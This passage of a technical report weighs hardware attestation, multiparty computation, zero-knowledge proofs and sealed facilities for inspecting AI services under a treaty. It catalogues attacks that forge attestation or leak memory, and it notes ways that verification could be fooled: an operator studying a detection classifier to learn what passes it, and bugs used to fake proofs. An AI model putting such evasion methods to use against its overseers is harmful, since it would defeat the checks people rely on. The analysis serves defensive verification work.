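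SC Media reports that Sardar's group tested seven methods of binding them, and that none prevented this kind of relay. The vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, is rated high severity. Affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. A working group at the IETF, which develops internet standards, is adding formal verification to its work on attestation, but SC Media notes that users would still have to trust the hardware manufacturer.

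SC Media attributes the flaw to the protocol checking whether the software is intact instead of where the server is. An inspection can have the same flaw even if it binds the keys correctly. In the session described earlier, the agreed program puts a hash of its public key in the report, which stops the inspector from substituting its own key. But if the inspector runs the agreed program on a second genuine machine fitted with an interposer, the measurement is still correct and the key still belongs to the program, yet the inspector can read the record once the program decrypts it. The operator therefore has to know which machine is running the program and who has had access to it.

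The main cases differ most in the access they require:

| Attack | Access needed | Products affected | What the attacker gained | Cost of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | One-time access to a memory module | AMD SEV-SNP | False reports | About $10 |
| Battering RAM | Physical access to the server | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Ability to extract secrets and alter protected memory | Under €50 |
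| WireTap | Physical access to the server | Intel SGX with DDR4 | A signing key, and so false reports | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | Secret keys, and false reports on Intel | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop | One brief visit and control of the server's software | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 | Readable memory and false reports on TDX | $159 |
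| *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* | Software only | AMD EPYC Milan | The seed behind the signing keys, and so false reports | None |
| Mior | Control of the host's software | AMD SEV-SNP | Readable memory or false reports | None |
| SKYFALL | Control of the host's software | AMD SEV-SNP | Data from a confidential virtual machine | None |
| Attested TLS relay | A compromised machine to receive the data | WhatsApp's Private Processing, Contrast and others | Data meant for a legitimate server | Not published |

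### Why a stolen signing key does so much damage

A stolen signing key casts doubt on every report it could have signed, whereas the harm from a leaked customer document is limited to what the document contains.

If someone extracted the signing key from an inspection machine in March and the operator learns of it in September, every session in between might have been with an unprotected computer. The operator's random number shows that each report was made during its session, but anyone with the key could have made it. Some of these attacks leave no trace, so the operator may be unable to date the theft. It would then have to doubt every session since the first day on which anyone could have taken the key.

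Old reports also lose their value as evidence to other people. A treaty body reviewing an inspection two years later couldn't distinguish the original report from a recent forgery. The operator could guard against this by publishing a hash of each report when it arrives, which would at least prove that the report existed at that time.

Stealing the signing key doesn't automatically expose the records. If an earlier session actually ran on a protected machine, the program created its own encryption keys, so the stolen key can't decrypt what the operator sent.

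A dishonest inspector could steal a key without touching the facility's machines, by buying a similar server and extracting its key in a private laboratory. Chuang and colleagues point out that they can use one leaked key to sign forged reports on any computer. An operator that accepted reports from any genuine Intel chip would not notice that the inspector's reports were forged.

A breach of one machine does more damage when machines share secrets. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain system that used SGX to keep its users' transactions confidential. Every machine that validated transactions held the same master key, so extracting secrets from one machine was enough to expose the whole network. An inspection facility should avoid this by giving each session its own keys.

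### Why chip makers exclude physical attacks

Intel and AMD don't deny that these attacks work. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company won't mitigate TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says such attacks remain out of scope, the position the company had already taken on WireTap and Battering RAM. De Meulemeester and colleagues told both companies about DDRop before publishing it.

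A product's threat model is the list of attacks it is meant to withstand. Asad and colleagues explain that SEV-SNP's threat model covers an attacker who controls the software on the host. Defending against someone who can probe the hardware is much more expensive, and chip makers usually leave that to whoever runs the building. In most clouds, the same company runs the hypervisor and the building. SEV-SNP is therefore designed to withstand attacks by that company through software, but it relies on the company not to tamper with the hardware.

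Excluding physical attacks from the threat model makes some sense for ordinary cloud computing. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company is mainly worried about hackers, other customers and the occasional dishonest administrator. Few of these people can physically reach the servers, and the cloud company would lose a lot of business if it helped them. Asad and colleagues think the recent attacks confirm that physical attacks should be excluded.

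The arrangement fails when the host is a suspect. Blockchain networks faced this problem early because many let anyone join with a machine in any location, as long as it produced a valid attestation report. The WireTap researchers recommended that such networks stop admitting arbitrary machines. Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025) had already observed in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* that attestation doesn't identify the company hosting a machine, so a user can't judge the risk of a physical attack.

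A treaty inspection is a harder case than a blockchain because the party holding the machine may be a state with trained staff, good equipment and as much time as it likes. Even if a private company holds the machine, De Meulemeester and colleagues note that a government could compel access to it. They also mention contractors with access to the racks and suppliers who fit an interposer before delivery. An inspector that uses SEV-SNP or TDX to prove its own honesty is relying on a product whose makers have explicitly declined to defend against such physical attacks.

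### The maker's keys and factories

All these attacks target chips that the manufacturer made as intended. The manufacturer could forge attestation reports without any such attack, because it decides which keys count as genuine.

Some of the secrets used to sign attestation reports exist outside the chips. AMD lets cloud companies sign reports with a key called a VLEK instead of the key that each chip derives for itself. Sakurai explains that AMD's key service manages the seeds for VLEKs. A VLEK signature gives customers useful evidence about which cloud company runs a machine, but a state able to pressure AMD or break into the service might obtain signing keys without physical access to a server. The parties to a treaty would probably do better to require the chip-derived key.

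Even perfect key management can't rule out a modified chip. Cankaya and colleagues list some of the threats behind the finding by Ilhan and colleagues (2026) that no single technique is enough to verify one:

- A component design bought from another company can contain a malicious function.
- A factory can alter the chemical treatment of a few transistors, a change known as a dopant-level Trojan.
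- Somebody can put a different piece of silicon inside the finished package.

An update cannot repair a chip altered in any of these ways once it is in use. The chip might, for example, generate predictable encryption keys. The state that arranged the alteration could then decrypt recorded traffic while the chip passed every attestation check.

An assessor can't rule this out by testing a sample of chips unless it also knows that the rest came from the same batch and that nobody has replaced them since. The survey's conclusion leaves open whether combining several techniques would be enough.

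### How well the remedies work

Firmware updates are the easiest remedy and work well against a careless company. AMD's check for duplicate addresses stopped BadRAM, and an operator can refuse to deal with a machine that hasn't installed it. But a dishonest company that owns the machine can use an interposer instead. Intel has indicated it can't change its memory encryption with an update, so Chuang and colleagues expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. A lasting solution would need different hardware, such as encryption that varies with every write or memory inside the processor's package. Sakurai doesn't think it's realistic to wait for such hardware.

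Updates protect even less against a state with influence over the chip maker, because the maker writes and signs them, and the state might get it to sign the state's own version.

Guards can stop an attack that no update can fix, provided they don't report to the party under suspicion. They would need to watch the hardware constantly, because a visitor can install DDRop in minutes. They would also need to inspect the memory modules before installation.

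The risks of a physical attack depend on who houses the machines. If the operator does, an attack gives it few new secrets because it already has its customers' records, but it could steal the inspector's secret detection model or forge a favourable verdict. Housing the machines with the inspector reverses these risks. Data owners should therefore prefer the operator's premises, but an inspector probably wouldn't trust the results unless its own staff could also watch the machines.

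TEE Anchor tries to connect the guarded building to the attestation report. An organisation that looks after a group of machines reads each processor's unique number and signs a certificate for it. A client performs the usual attestation, then checks that the processor in the report has a certificate from an organisation the client trusts. Sakurai's prototype added about five milliseconds to this check. The organisation can withdraw a certificate immediately when it sells a machine or suspects tampering, without waiting for the chip maker.

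This would defeat an inspector that extracted a key from a server at home, because Intel's certificate ties the stolen key to the processor it came from, which wouldn't be on the organisation's list. Sakurai also discusses using the system against the relay attacks on attested TLS.

But Sakurai assumes that attackers can't physically reach the organisation's machines. The certificate names whoever is responsible for guarding a machine but gives no evidence that they guarded it properly. It would help an operator avoid a careless host, but it would be worthless if a dishonest inspector signed the certificates for its own facility. The operator or a joint body would have to examine the machines and sign instead. A state that could make the chip maker certify a false key could presumably also attach an approved processor's number to that key.

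Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements also let an owner sign for its Intel machines, but not for others. Data Center Execution Assurance adds a separate security chip or a virtual version of one, which takes 300 to 550 milliseconds to respond and gives attackers another component to target. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a zero-knowledge proof could show that a machine belongs to some approved cloud without disclosing which. All of these establish who hosts the machine, but they don't protect against an untrustworthy host.

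If a security chip's design is public, experts from both sides can search it for flaws and deliberate back doors. This should help against careless manufacturers, and might have exposed weaknesses like those in Milan's security processor sooner. Cankaya and colleagues think transparent designs and supply chains could help both sides trust a component. However, the factory may still depart from the published design, and an open design does not stop an interposer.

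*2.5D Root of Trust* (2026) suggests a way to reduce how much manufacturing has to be trusted. Modern processors often combine several small chips, called chiplets, on a shared base layer. Under the proposal, a trusted domestic factory would make an active base layer that carries all communication between the chiplets. Monitors in this layer would block forbidden transfers, such as an attempt to copy secret keys into shared memory. The base layer can use older manufacturing technology, with features of 65 or 90 nanometres, so a country could make it without a leading-edge plant.

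Relying on a "domestic" factory is a problem for a treaty, because a factory that one side trusts would be suspect to the other. The base layer also controls only what chiplets send to each other, so a malicious chiplet might store data internally until someone removed the chiplet from the building.

Running the same test on chips from several vendors makes the verdict more trustworthy, but it also makes it harder to ensure that no one retains the data. Two states are unlikely to control the same manufacturers, so if an American chip and a Chinese chip must agree, a cheat would have to compromise both to fake the verdict. However, both machines hold a readable copy of the record, and a thief needs to break into only one of them. Chips from different companies may also share the same weakness, as DDRop affects both Intel and AMD.

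Using hardware from several vendors would protect the data only if each machine received a piece that revealed nothing by itself. An attacker would then have to compromise machines from different vendors to reconstruct a single record.

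## Secure multiparty computation and zero-knowledge proofs

Since the 1970s, cryptographers have been able to split data into pieces that individually reveal nothing about it. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets the holders of the pieces calculate with them without reassembling the data. With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator checks its own record and proves to the inspector that it did so correctly, without revealing the record. Both methods are much slower than a trusted execution environment (TEE), but neither requires one side to trust the other's chips.

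### Calculating with shares

Suppose two companies want to know the total of their private numbers, 37 and 20. They use two servers, A and B, and do all arithmetic modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits of any result. The company with 37 picks a random number, say 81, and sends it to server A. It sends 56 to server B, because 81 + 56 = 137, which is 37 modulo 100. The other company splits 20 into 45 and 75 in the same way. These pieces are called shares.

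| | Server A | Server B | Total modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 37 | 81 | 56 | 37 |
| Shares of 20 | 45 | 75 | 20 |
| Sum of each server's shares | 26 | 31 | 57 |

Each server adds its own shares and publishes the sum. Anyone can then add the two sums, 26 and 31, to get 57, although neither server has seen either input, 37 or 20.

Server A could keep the 81 forever without learning anything from it. If the secret were 0, server B's share would be 19, and if the secret were 99, it would be 18. Every possible secret matches exactly one share for server B, so the 81 is no evidence for one secret over another, and a faster computer wouldn't change that.

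The answer itself can still reveal private information. The company that contributed 20 can subtract it from 57 and learn the other company's number. Similarly, an inspector could ask whether a record mentions a particular project, and the answer would leak information even if the protocol worked perfectly. The two sides therefore have to agree on the calculation in advance, just as they have to agree on the program in a TEE.

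Multiplication is harder because it mixes the two servers' shares. A standard method starts with two random numbers, *u* and *v*, and their product *w*. The servers hold shares of all three, but neither knows their values. To multiply *x* by *y*, the servers reveal *d* = *x* − *u* and *e* = *y* − *v*, which disclose nothing because *u* and *v* are random. Each server can then work out its share of

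*xy* = *w* + *dv* + *eu* + *de*

If *x* = 37, *y* = 20, *u* = 12 and *v* = 5, then *d* = 25 and *e* = 15, and the formula gives 60 + 125 + 180 + 375 = 740, which is 37 × 20. (Modulo 100, the servers would get 40, so real systems use a much larger modulus.) Each multiplication uses up fresh random numbers and requires the servers to exchange messages. A language model does roughly one multiplication per parameter for every token, and it uses other functions that are harder than multiplication to calculate with shares.

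### Whether the servers pooled their shares

If servers A and B ever combine their shares, 81 and 56, they recover the 37. They could do this during the calculation or ten years later, over any network or by carrying a disk. The published result would be the same whether or not they did. Nobody can verify that the servers never pooled their shares, for the same reason that nobody can verify that a file was never copied.

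MPC still makes retention harder. One dishonest party can keep a copy of a readable record, but if the record is split into shares between two servers, both have to cooperate to reconstruct it. Some designs are weaker because they don't need every server to cooperate. In PUMA, an MPC system for language models published in 2023, any two of the three servers can reconstruct the data. An assessor should find out who controls each server and whether the same cloud company, administrator or government can gain access to more than one.

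The operator could run one of the two servers. The inspector would then hold only a share of the record and couldn't read the record without the operator's help. The operator already has the record, so it would gain no new access. This seems the best arrangement for preventing retention. The inspector could also supply its detection model as shares, which would keep the model secret from the operator.

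The drawback is that many MPC protocols assume semi-honest parties, which follow the protocol but try to learn whatever they can from the messages they receive. The operator has an interest in the verdict, and if it is hiding violations, it might alter its shares to change the result. Some protocols detect this, but they require more computation. The inspector also has to confirm that the shares add up to the record the gateway hashed, perhaps by having the servers compute the hash from the shares, and this check adds more computation.

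### The cost of running a language model on shares

*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to check AI services, credits PUMA with the first test of MPC on a model with 7 billion parameters. PUMA took about five minutes to generate each token and assumed semi-honest servers. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) measured about 25 tokens a second from a 32-billion-parameter model running normally on one GPU. PUMA was about 7,500 times slower per token with a much smaller model, although the hardware was different.

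Newer systems are faster, but according to *From Models to Services*, most tests stop at models the size of BERT, a 2018 text-analysis model with at most a few hundred million parameters. The survey still reports delays orders of magnitude longer than in normal use. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) attributes much of MPC's overhead to communication between the parties, which faster processors don't reduce.

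*FuseFSS* (2026) tests a faster kind of MPC on two servers, each with a current NVIDIA GPU. The servers prepare keys beforehand so that they have less to exchange during the calculation. The tests cover only 128 tokens at a time and assume semi-honest servers. The servers also learn the sizes of the data they process, so an inspector might learn the length of a prompt even if it can't read the prompt.

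### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets one party compute on data that it can't decrypt. In an inspection, the operator would encrypt the record and keep the only key. The inspector would run its detection program on the encrypted record and send the encrypted verdict back to the operator to decrypt.

The numbers above give a toy version. Suppose the operator keeps 56 and 75 as keys and sends the inspector only 81 and 45. The inspector adds them to get 26 and sends that back. The operator adds its keys to get 31, then adds 26 and 31 to get 57. This toy version needs a new key for every number and can't multiply, whereas practical schemes can use one key for a large amount of data and can both add and multiply.

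Giving the operator the key helps data owners, because the operator sees every result before the inspector does and can refuse to release anything longer than a verdict. However, the operator could also lie about the verdict, so it would have to prove that it decrypted the verdict correctly, which it can do with a zero-knowledge proof.

Homomorphic encryption leaves the inspector with an encrypted copy of the whole record. Unlike a single share, that copy is only as safe as the key and the encryption. The method is also very slow, and Gloria Z writes that researchers seem to agree that TEEs are more practical for private AI services.

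### How an operator proves what its model did

A zero-knowledge proof for a sampled record has four stages:

1. **Commitment.** The operator publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which it can reuse for later proofs. It also commits to each prompt and answer, and the gateway's hashes can fix what those commitments must contain.
2. **Statement.** The inspector picks a record, and the operator has to prove that this committed output came from this committed model on this committed input.
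3. **Proof.** The operator runs the model on the record, commits to the intermediate results and generates a proof that each step follows from the one before.
4. **Check.** The inspector runs a program on the commitments and the proof, and the program accepts or rejects them. It doesn't need the weights, the prompt or the answer.

The check takes much less work than running the model because a random test can expose a false calculation. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. To test a claim that *A* × *B* = *C*, one can pick a random list of numbers *r* and check whether

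*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and *C* the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If *r* = (2, 3), then *Br* = (28, 38), and *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* both equal (104, 236). If somebody had changed the 50 to 51, *Cr* would be (104, 239) and the test would fail. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the full matrix multiplication takes about 69 billion multiplications of individual numbers, while this test takes about 50 million.

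Proof systems extend this idea to every step of a model. The operator commits to all the values before it learns the random numbers, so it can't adjust a false result to fit them. In practice, the operator usually gets the random numbers by hashing everything it has committed to so far, which avoids a live exchange with the inspector. In Solberg's system, the upper bound on the chance of accepting a false claim is about 1 in 2¹⁰³.

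The operator also has to hide the values that the test would otherwise reveal, which it does by mixing in random numbers, much as the 81 hid the 37. A proof is zero-knowledge if somebody who knows only the statement, and may choose the test's random numbers in advance, could produce a fake that looks just like a real proof. The inspector therefore learns nothing about the record from a real proof except that the statement is true, and can keep the proof indefinitely without retaining any of the record's content.

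A zero-knowledge proof removes the inspector's copy of the data, but the operator still needs the prompt, the answer and the weights to generate the proof, so the archive behind the gateway remains.

The operator also has to know any detection model the inspector wants to use. To show that a conversation is permitted, the operator could run an agreed classifier on the committed record and prove that the result was "permitted". The inspector could keep the classifier secret with MPC, but with a zero-knowledge proof the operator could study it and learn what gets past it. Proofs are better suited to public tests. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed proving a model's score on a test in this way, so that outsiders can check a developer's claims about a closed model.

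### Proofs that still disclose data

Some proofs of AI calculations aren't zero-knowledge, and an assessor could easily miss the difference. Solberg's system, Sable, proves that a model produced a particular text, but each proof reveals some values from inside the calculation. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a model's secret weights. An inspector requesting 3,200 proofs a day, the number of samples in the earlier example, would reach that total in six days. Solberg recommends the current version of Sable for open-weight models, whose weights are public anyway.

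*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a check that takes much less computation. The operator commits to its calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals a small random part of it, which the inspector verifies in about 12 milliseconds. But the inspector receives the revealed weights and intermediate values in readable form, a few megabytes at a time, so it could retain them just as it could retain samples of the data.

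A zero-knowledge proof system can also leak information if the operator sometimes fails to produce a proof. Several systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which is easier to prove. The two versions sometimes produce different words, so an honest operator that served the normal version may be unable to prove its answer. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that these failures depend on hidden values inside the model, so an observer who sees enough failures can learn something about those values. A proof's size and the time it takes can leak information in the same way, and Song requires both to be independent of the secrets.

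The operator can avoid these failures by using the whole-number version for its customers too, but this changes the product. In Solberg's tests on Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions had the same most likely next token 86.3% of the time. For two other models, the whole-number version's scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics were within 1.7 percentage points of the original's.

Most of these systems also assume that the checker is a customer who already knows the prompt and the answer. An inspector must not see either, so the proof has to refer to commitments to them and show that these match the gateway's hashes. This may not add much proving time. Solberg measured 0.16 seconds for most of the work of proving hashes over about 4 megabytes of data, but that was for the BLAKE3 hash function and didn't include zero-knowledge.

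### What a proof leaves open

A proof covers only the computing the operator declares. An operator could honestly prove every sampled answer while training a forbidden model on other chips. Baker and colleagues therefore treat undeclared computing as a separate problem, which requires accounting for known data centres and searching for hidden ones.

A proof doesn't show which machine did the work. Song explains that it shows only that the operator has a record of a valid calculation. The operator could have served the answer from one computer and rerun the calculation on another to generate the proof. This is harmless if the only concern is whether the answer came from the right model, but it means proofs can't replace the gateway or a count of the chips.

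The two sides might also prove compliance with a bad rule. Baker and colleagues give as examples a limit on the number of operations in a training run and a maximum score on a risk test. A proof could show that a model met either limit, but not that the model is safe.

### Measured costs of proofs

In June 2026, Gloria Z wrote that zero-knowledge proofs slow AI models down by several orders of magnitude. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which cut the slowdown to less than 100-fold for a very large model. Its developers suggest that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

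Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports FlashProve's performance with Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. On one H100 GPU with 24 CPU cores, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second. It needs about 72 times as much GPU time as a fast ordinary service on eight H100s, or about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and a single CPU thread can check it in about 21 seconds.

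| System | Method | Model | Hardware | Measured time | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | MPC | 7 billion parameters | Three servers | About 5 minutes per generated token | 300 s |
| zkLLM | Zero-knowledge proof | Llama 2, 13 billion | One A100 | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | 0.39 s |
| FlashProve | Zero-knowledge proof | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | One H100 | 223 s for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 0.009 s |
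| Sable | Proof without zero-knowledge | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 0.023 s |

zkLLM is an earlier system that Solberg uses for comparison. Per parameter and token, it took 40 to 64 times as long as Sable, partly because it ran on an older GPU. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same whole-number model, or about 90 times as long as a fast conventional version. At public rental prices, proving 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents.

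These proofs check different things. Solberg notes that a FlashProve proof normally covers one token, the model's most probable continuation of a given text. Most AI services pick tokens partly at random, and FlashProve doesn't check that choice. It has an optional mode that checks every token of a stored answer by a looser standard. Sable checks the whole answer, including the random choices and the point where the model stopped.

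Song reduces the work by proving only a random sample of the steps behind each answer. The method keeps the model's normal arithmetic and allows for small rounding differences, but a limited amount of cheating always gets through. Under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass.

A stricter threshold requires more samples, as it does with the gateway's records. Song assumes that a dishonest provider might retry up to 2⁶⁴ times with different random choices, and requires the provider's overall chance of success to stay below 1 in 2⁴⁰. Each attempt's chance of success must therefore be below 1 in 2¹⁰⁴. With the threshold at one half, this takes 105 samples from each of three groups, or 315 in total. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the total to 2,073.

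An inspector can reduce these numbers by supplying the random choices after the operator has committed to its records, so the operator can't keep retrying in private. Song's version allows fewer retries and a somewhat higher chance of error, and needs only 153 samples at the one-half threshold. A proof of this kind took 450 seconds of GPU time for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model.

### What the methods assume

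MPC keeps data private only if the number of colluding parties stays below a limit, and most of the fast versions also require the parties to follow the protocol. If a system uses only simple secret sharing, no mathematical discovery could let someone read the data from a single share. Many practical MPC systems also use encryption, either to speed up multiplication or to work with only two parties, and that encryption could be broken.

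Homomorphic encryption generally relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. FlashProve and Sable rely mainly on hash functions. Their security analyses treat the hash function as if its outputs were completely random, which is not true of any real function. zkLLM relies on elliptic curve cryptography, which large quantum computers could break. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) cites an estimate by Google's researchers that early quantum computers could break some elliptic curve keys in as little as nine minutes.

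Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard, and a new algorithm would do the same damage whether a person or an AI system discovered it. It might not affect every scheme, and if it is faster only on enormous problems, it might affect none, because an attacker has to break a hash or key of one fixed size. For each scheme, an assessor should look for recent attacks on the exact hash function, curve or lattice it uses.

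The damage to data owners would also depend on which scheme was broken. Breaking a proof system's hash function might let a dishonest operator prove false statements, but old proofs may still reveal nothing if random numbers alone hide their contents. Breaking homomorphic encryption would expose every encrypted record that an inspector kept, so it is a riskier choice for data that must stay secret for decades.

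Software bugs may be a more immediate danger than new mathematics. Google published a zero-knowledge proof that it had designed an efficient quantum circuit for attacking elliptic curves. Trail of Bits then exploited bugs in Google's prover code to produce a proof of a better circuit, without making any advance in quantum computing. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims still stand. A dishonest operator could use a similar bug to fake a proof that it had followed a rule it had broken.

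FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, to prove that their protocol is sound and zero-knowledge. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean to compare with the fast one. But according to Pogorelec, they don't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, and the prover isn't formally verified. The prover handles the secret data, so a mistake in it might put private information into a proof that the inspector keeps.

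### Which checks are affordable now

An operator already has enough computing power to prove a small random sample of its requests. FlashProve handles 24 requests in 223 seconds, so one H100 could prove 3,200 requests a day in a little over eight hours, if each were no longer than 1,024 tokens and all came from a model like Llama 4 Maverick. The inspector could check a day's proofs in under an hour on 24 CPU cores and would need about 60 gigabytes to store them. FlashProve's commitment to the weights covers about 16 million requests, or about 14 years' worth at this rate. However, each proof would normally cover only one token, and someone would first have to adapt FlashProve to hide the prompts and answers from the inspector.

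Proving runs of small classifiers is also feasible. Solberg cites zkGPT, which proves a run of GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, in about 22 seconds on a 16-core CPU. At that rate, one such machine could prove a classifier of that size's runs on 3,200 short records in less than a day. Some published results for small models are less well supported. *NanoZK* (2026) measured complete layers only for models narrower than GPT-2 and projected its results to GPT-2's size.

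MPC is practical only for small models or very few records. Even if a 7-billion-parameter model needed only the five minutes reported for PUMA to give a one-word verdict, 3,200 records would take one set of servers 11 days. A real record would take much longer, because the servers must process all of its text before producing a verdict.

Proving all of a data centre's work is still far too expensive. Cankaya expects states and companies to accept verification only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. At FlashProve's speed, a 10% budget would be enough to prove roughly one token in every 700 to 900.

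Training is harder to prove than answering prompts because the weights keep changing. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves samples from a training run and needs 130.6 seconds for 512 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model. Committing to the weights takes another 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for that model. An operator would have to repeat this step for each version of the weights that the inspector samples, and a frontier model is many times larger than this one.

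Cankaya therefore plans to examine samples in isolated facilities at first and to switch to zero-knowledge proofs if they become the better choice.

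## Isolated inspection facilities and proof of erasure

In an isolated facility, the inspection software reads the sampled records in full. Walls, guards and one-way cables are supposed to let only a verdict out, and someone wipes the machines afterwards. An assessor has to check what data can leave while the machines are running and what data remains on them after they stop.

### Where the facility would stand

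Harack and colleagues describe an ideal they call verifiable confidential computing, in which nobody else can tell what an operator computed, but the operator can later prove exactly and completely what it did. They see two ways to come close. Commitments to the code and data being processed could come from AI chips with a confidential computing mode, or from hardware in the data centre's network, much as the gateway produces them. Both approaches need a building where machines read the records, because the operator later brings the readable data to a second data centre for testing.

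Harack and colleagues would put this building under neutral control, perhaps in a third country. Both sides would inspect the hardware and watch it constantly, and nothing would normally enter or leave unless both agreed. The host government could still seize the building by force, so each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device there that has memory.

Cankaya would put the facility inside the operator's own data centre, so that confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form. But every monitored data centre would then need its own facility, and each one adds another place where a mistake could leak data to the inspector. Cankaya leaves open whether a few shared facilities would be safer.

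Nobody has built either version. Baker and colleagues list small clusters that both sides can physically secure among the infrastructure that verification still needs.

### Sealing the room

In Cankaya's design, the inspector's challenges enter through a data diode, a link that carries signals in only one direction. The sending end has a laser but no receiver, and the receiving end has no laser. The operator also attaches optical splitters on both sides of the diode to watch for light travelling the wrong way. Harack and colleagues suggest that if the facility has no cable, couriers could bring encrypted files and deliver the keys separately. The sender can encrypt each key so that only one particular machine inside the facility can use it.

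It's fairly easy to make sure a room has no unauthorised cables. Harack and colleagues warn that blocking every useful electromagnetic signal is much harder, and sound and power lines can carry data too. For the main data centre, Cankaya recommends enclosures, power-line filters and jammers that drown out faint signals. Cankaya thinks keeping hidden channels below a few kilobits a second is much more achievable than eliminating them.

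That target makes sense for catching an operator that secretly runs AI models, but it's far too loose for an inspection facility. A channel of one kilobit a second carries 10.8 megabytes a day. If a typical record is 1,000 tokens long, or about 4 kilobytes of text, that is enough for 2,700 of the 3,200 records in a day's sample. Cankaya says that even a few leaked bits could matter, because the inspector's own programmable machines handle customer data and model weights inside the facility. But the facility might fill only three server racks, so the two sides could guard it more carefully than would be practical for a whole data centre.

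Guarding an air-gapped room is awkward because the guards need information from it. Harack and colleagues ask how the two sides could check the monitoring equipment if it also had to be air-gapped, and suggest that a facility with a few tightly controlled outgoing lines may be easier to check. Cankaya's radio and sound sensors would send the inspector only an alarm, but an alarm that could sound in any second of the day can still convey about 16 bits through its timing.

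Cankaya would also record who enters and which devices they touch, and constantly monitor the cabling and outer perimeter. Randomly chosen splitters, diodes and sensors would be inspected more closely. Harack and colleagues note that AI chips often fail and that an inspector may have to attend every replacement. The failed part is the bigger worry for data owners, and the safest rule is that no component with memory leaves the facility intact.

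### Three machines that have to agree

Neither side will trust a machine that the other built. Cankaya proposes using at least three small clusters, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, with different hardware, software and suppliers. Each cluster has its own air gap. Splitters send every cluster the same inputs, and nothing, including the verdict, leaves the facility unless the clusters' outputs match. If the outputs differ, the two sides investigate.

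This stops a corrupt machine from adding anything to a verdict, because the other two wouldn't produce the same addition. It doesn't help if the agreed test is itself corrupt, so somebody still has to review the test.

Rerunning a large model takes AI chips that are too complicated for either side to verify. Cankaya would therefore attach them to a small, simple device. The device gives the chips the inputs and compares their output with the output the operator claims to have produced. It never shows the chips the claimed output, so a compromised chip can't fake a match. TrustGuard is a precedent for small checking devices. This research design releases a processor's output only after rechecking the work behind it, and its prototype needed only 3,543 lines of hardware code.

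The price is three readable copies of every record, and so three sets of machines to wipe.

### What nuclear inspectors learned

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem decades ago. A country that promises to dismantle warheads has to show that the object in a container is a warhead, but the radiation that identifies it also reveals details of its design. An information barrier is meant to solve this by having a detector measure the object and a closed computer analyse the measurement, so that the inspectors see only a yes or no. The host has to trust the device not to leak the design, and the inspectors have to trust that the host hasn't rigged the answer.

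Cankaya cites two examples. CIVET analyses the detector's data with jointly developed software, on simple hardware that both sides can inspect in full. TRIS uses custom hardware for one operation on a compressed radiation spectrum.

These systems showed that a device can evaluate a secret measurement without displaying it. Getting both sides to trust the electronics has been much harder. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked together on such barriers from 1996 to 2002 and demonstrated prototypes, but never put them into routine use. According to Cankaya, three decades of research failed to produce mutually trusted electronics more complex than extremely minimal chips. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

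Researchers at Princeton built an information barrier for warhead inspections using the 6502, a 1970s processor with a few thousand transistors, partly because nobody in the 1970s would have thought of sabotaging it for that purpose. A modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors. A warhead barrier also repeats one fixed measurement, whereas Cankaya wants AI inspectors to be able to change their software as the rules change, so the review would never end. Cankaya's three clusters don't require a machine that both sides trust, but nobody has tested them against a serious attacker.

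### How much a verdict can carry

Suppose the facility answers each of 3,200 challenges with a yes or a no. There are 2³²⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, so together they can carry at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes. If every other channel is closed, no program can send out more than that, even one that the inspector wrote to steal data and that no reviewer caught.

That is about a paragraph of text, but it could also hold twelve 256-bit encryption keys. One stolen key might decrypt a lot of data that the inspector had already recorded elsewhere. If the facility ran every day, a year of verdicts could carry 146 kilobytes.

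The two sides can make the bound much tighter by agreeing to stop and investigate after the third failure, since an honest operator expects nearly every record to pass. There are about 5.5 billion ways to have three failures or fewer among 3,200 records, so the bound falls to about 32 bits, or 4 bytes.

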